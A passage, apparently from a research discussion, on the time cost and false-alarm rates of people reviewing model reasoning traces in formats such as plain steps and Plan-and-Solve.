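Interactive formats did not slow students down on short problems, but Zhou and colleagues had prepared all the pages beforehand. In ordinary use, a model would have to generate each page before the review or while the reviewer waited.

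Checking every line takes much longer than ordinary reading. In the spray-can experiments, readers who checked each sentence for consistency spent about 6 seconds on the sentence with the missing premise, roughly 50% longer than ordinary readers. Citing support for a claim would take even longer. One trace that people examined with ReasonDiag had 97 steps. If each step took 10 seconds, a reviewer would need about 16 minutes. Asking only about the steps that lead to the conclusion would take less time, but a person or a tool would have to identify those steps.

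The ratio of false alarms to correct flags depends on how many traces are flawed. In the experiment with interactive formats, nine in ten solutions were flawed, but the proportion may be far lower in routine review. Suppose 5 traces in 100 are flawed and reviewers perform as they did in Lim and colleagues' study. They would flag about 5 flawed traces with either format, but they would also flag about 7 sound traces with plain steps and 18 with Plan-and-Solve. These rates come from small groups, and the errors in that study were not gaps in reasoning.

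An investigator with only a few traces to read may accept many false alarms and could require a cited line for every important claim. An ordinary user might do better with plain steps and a clear mark wherever a step is missing.
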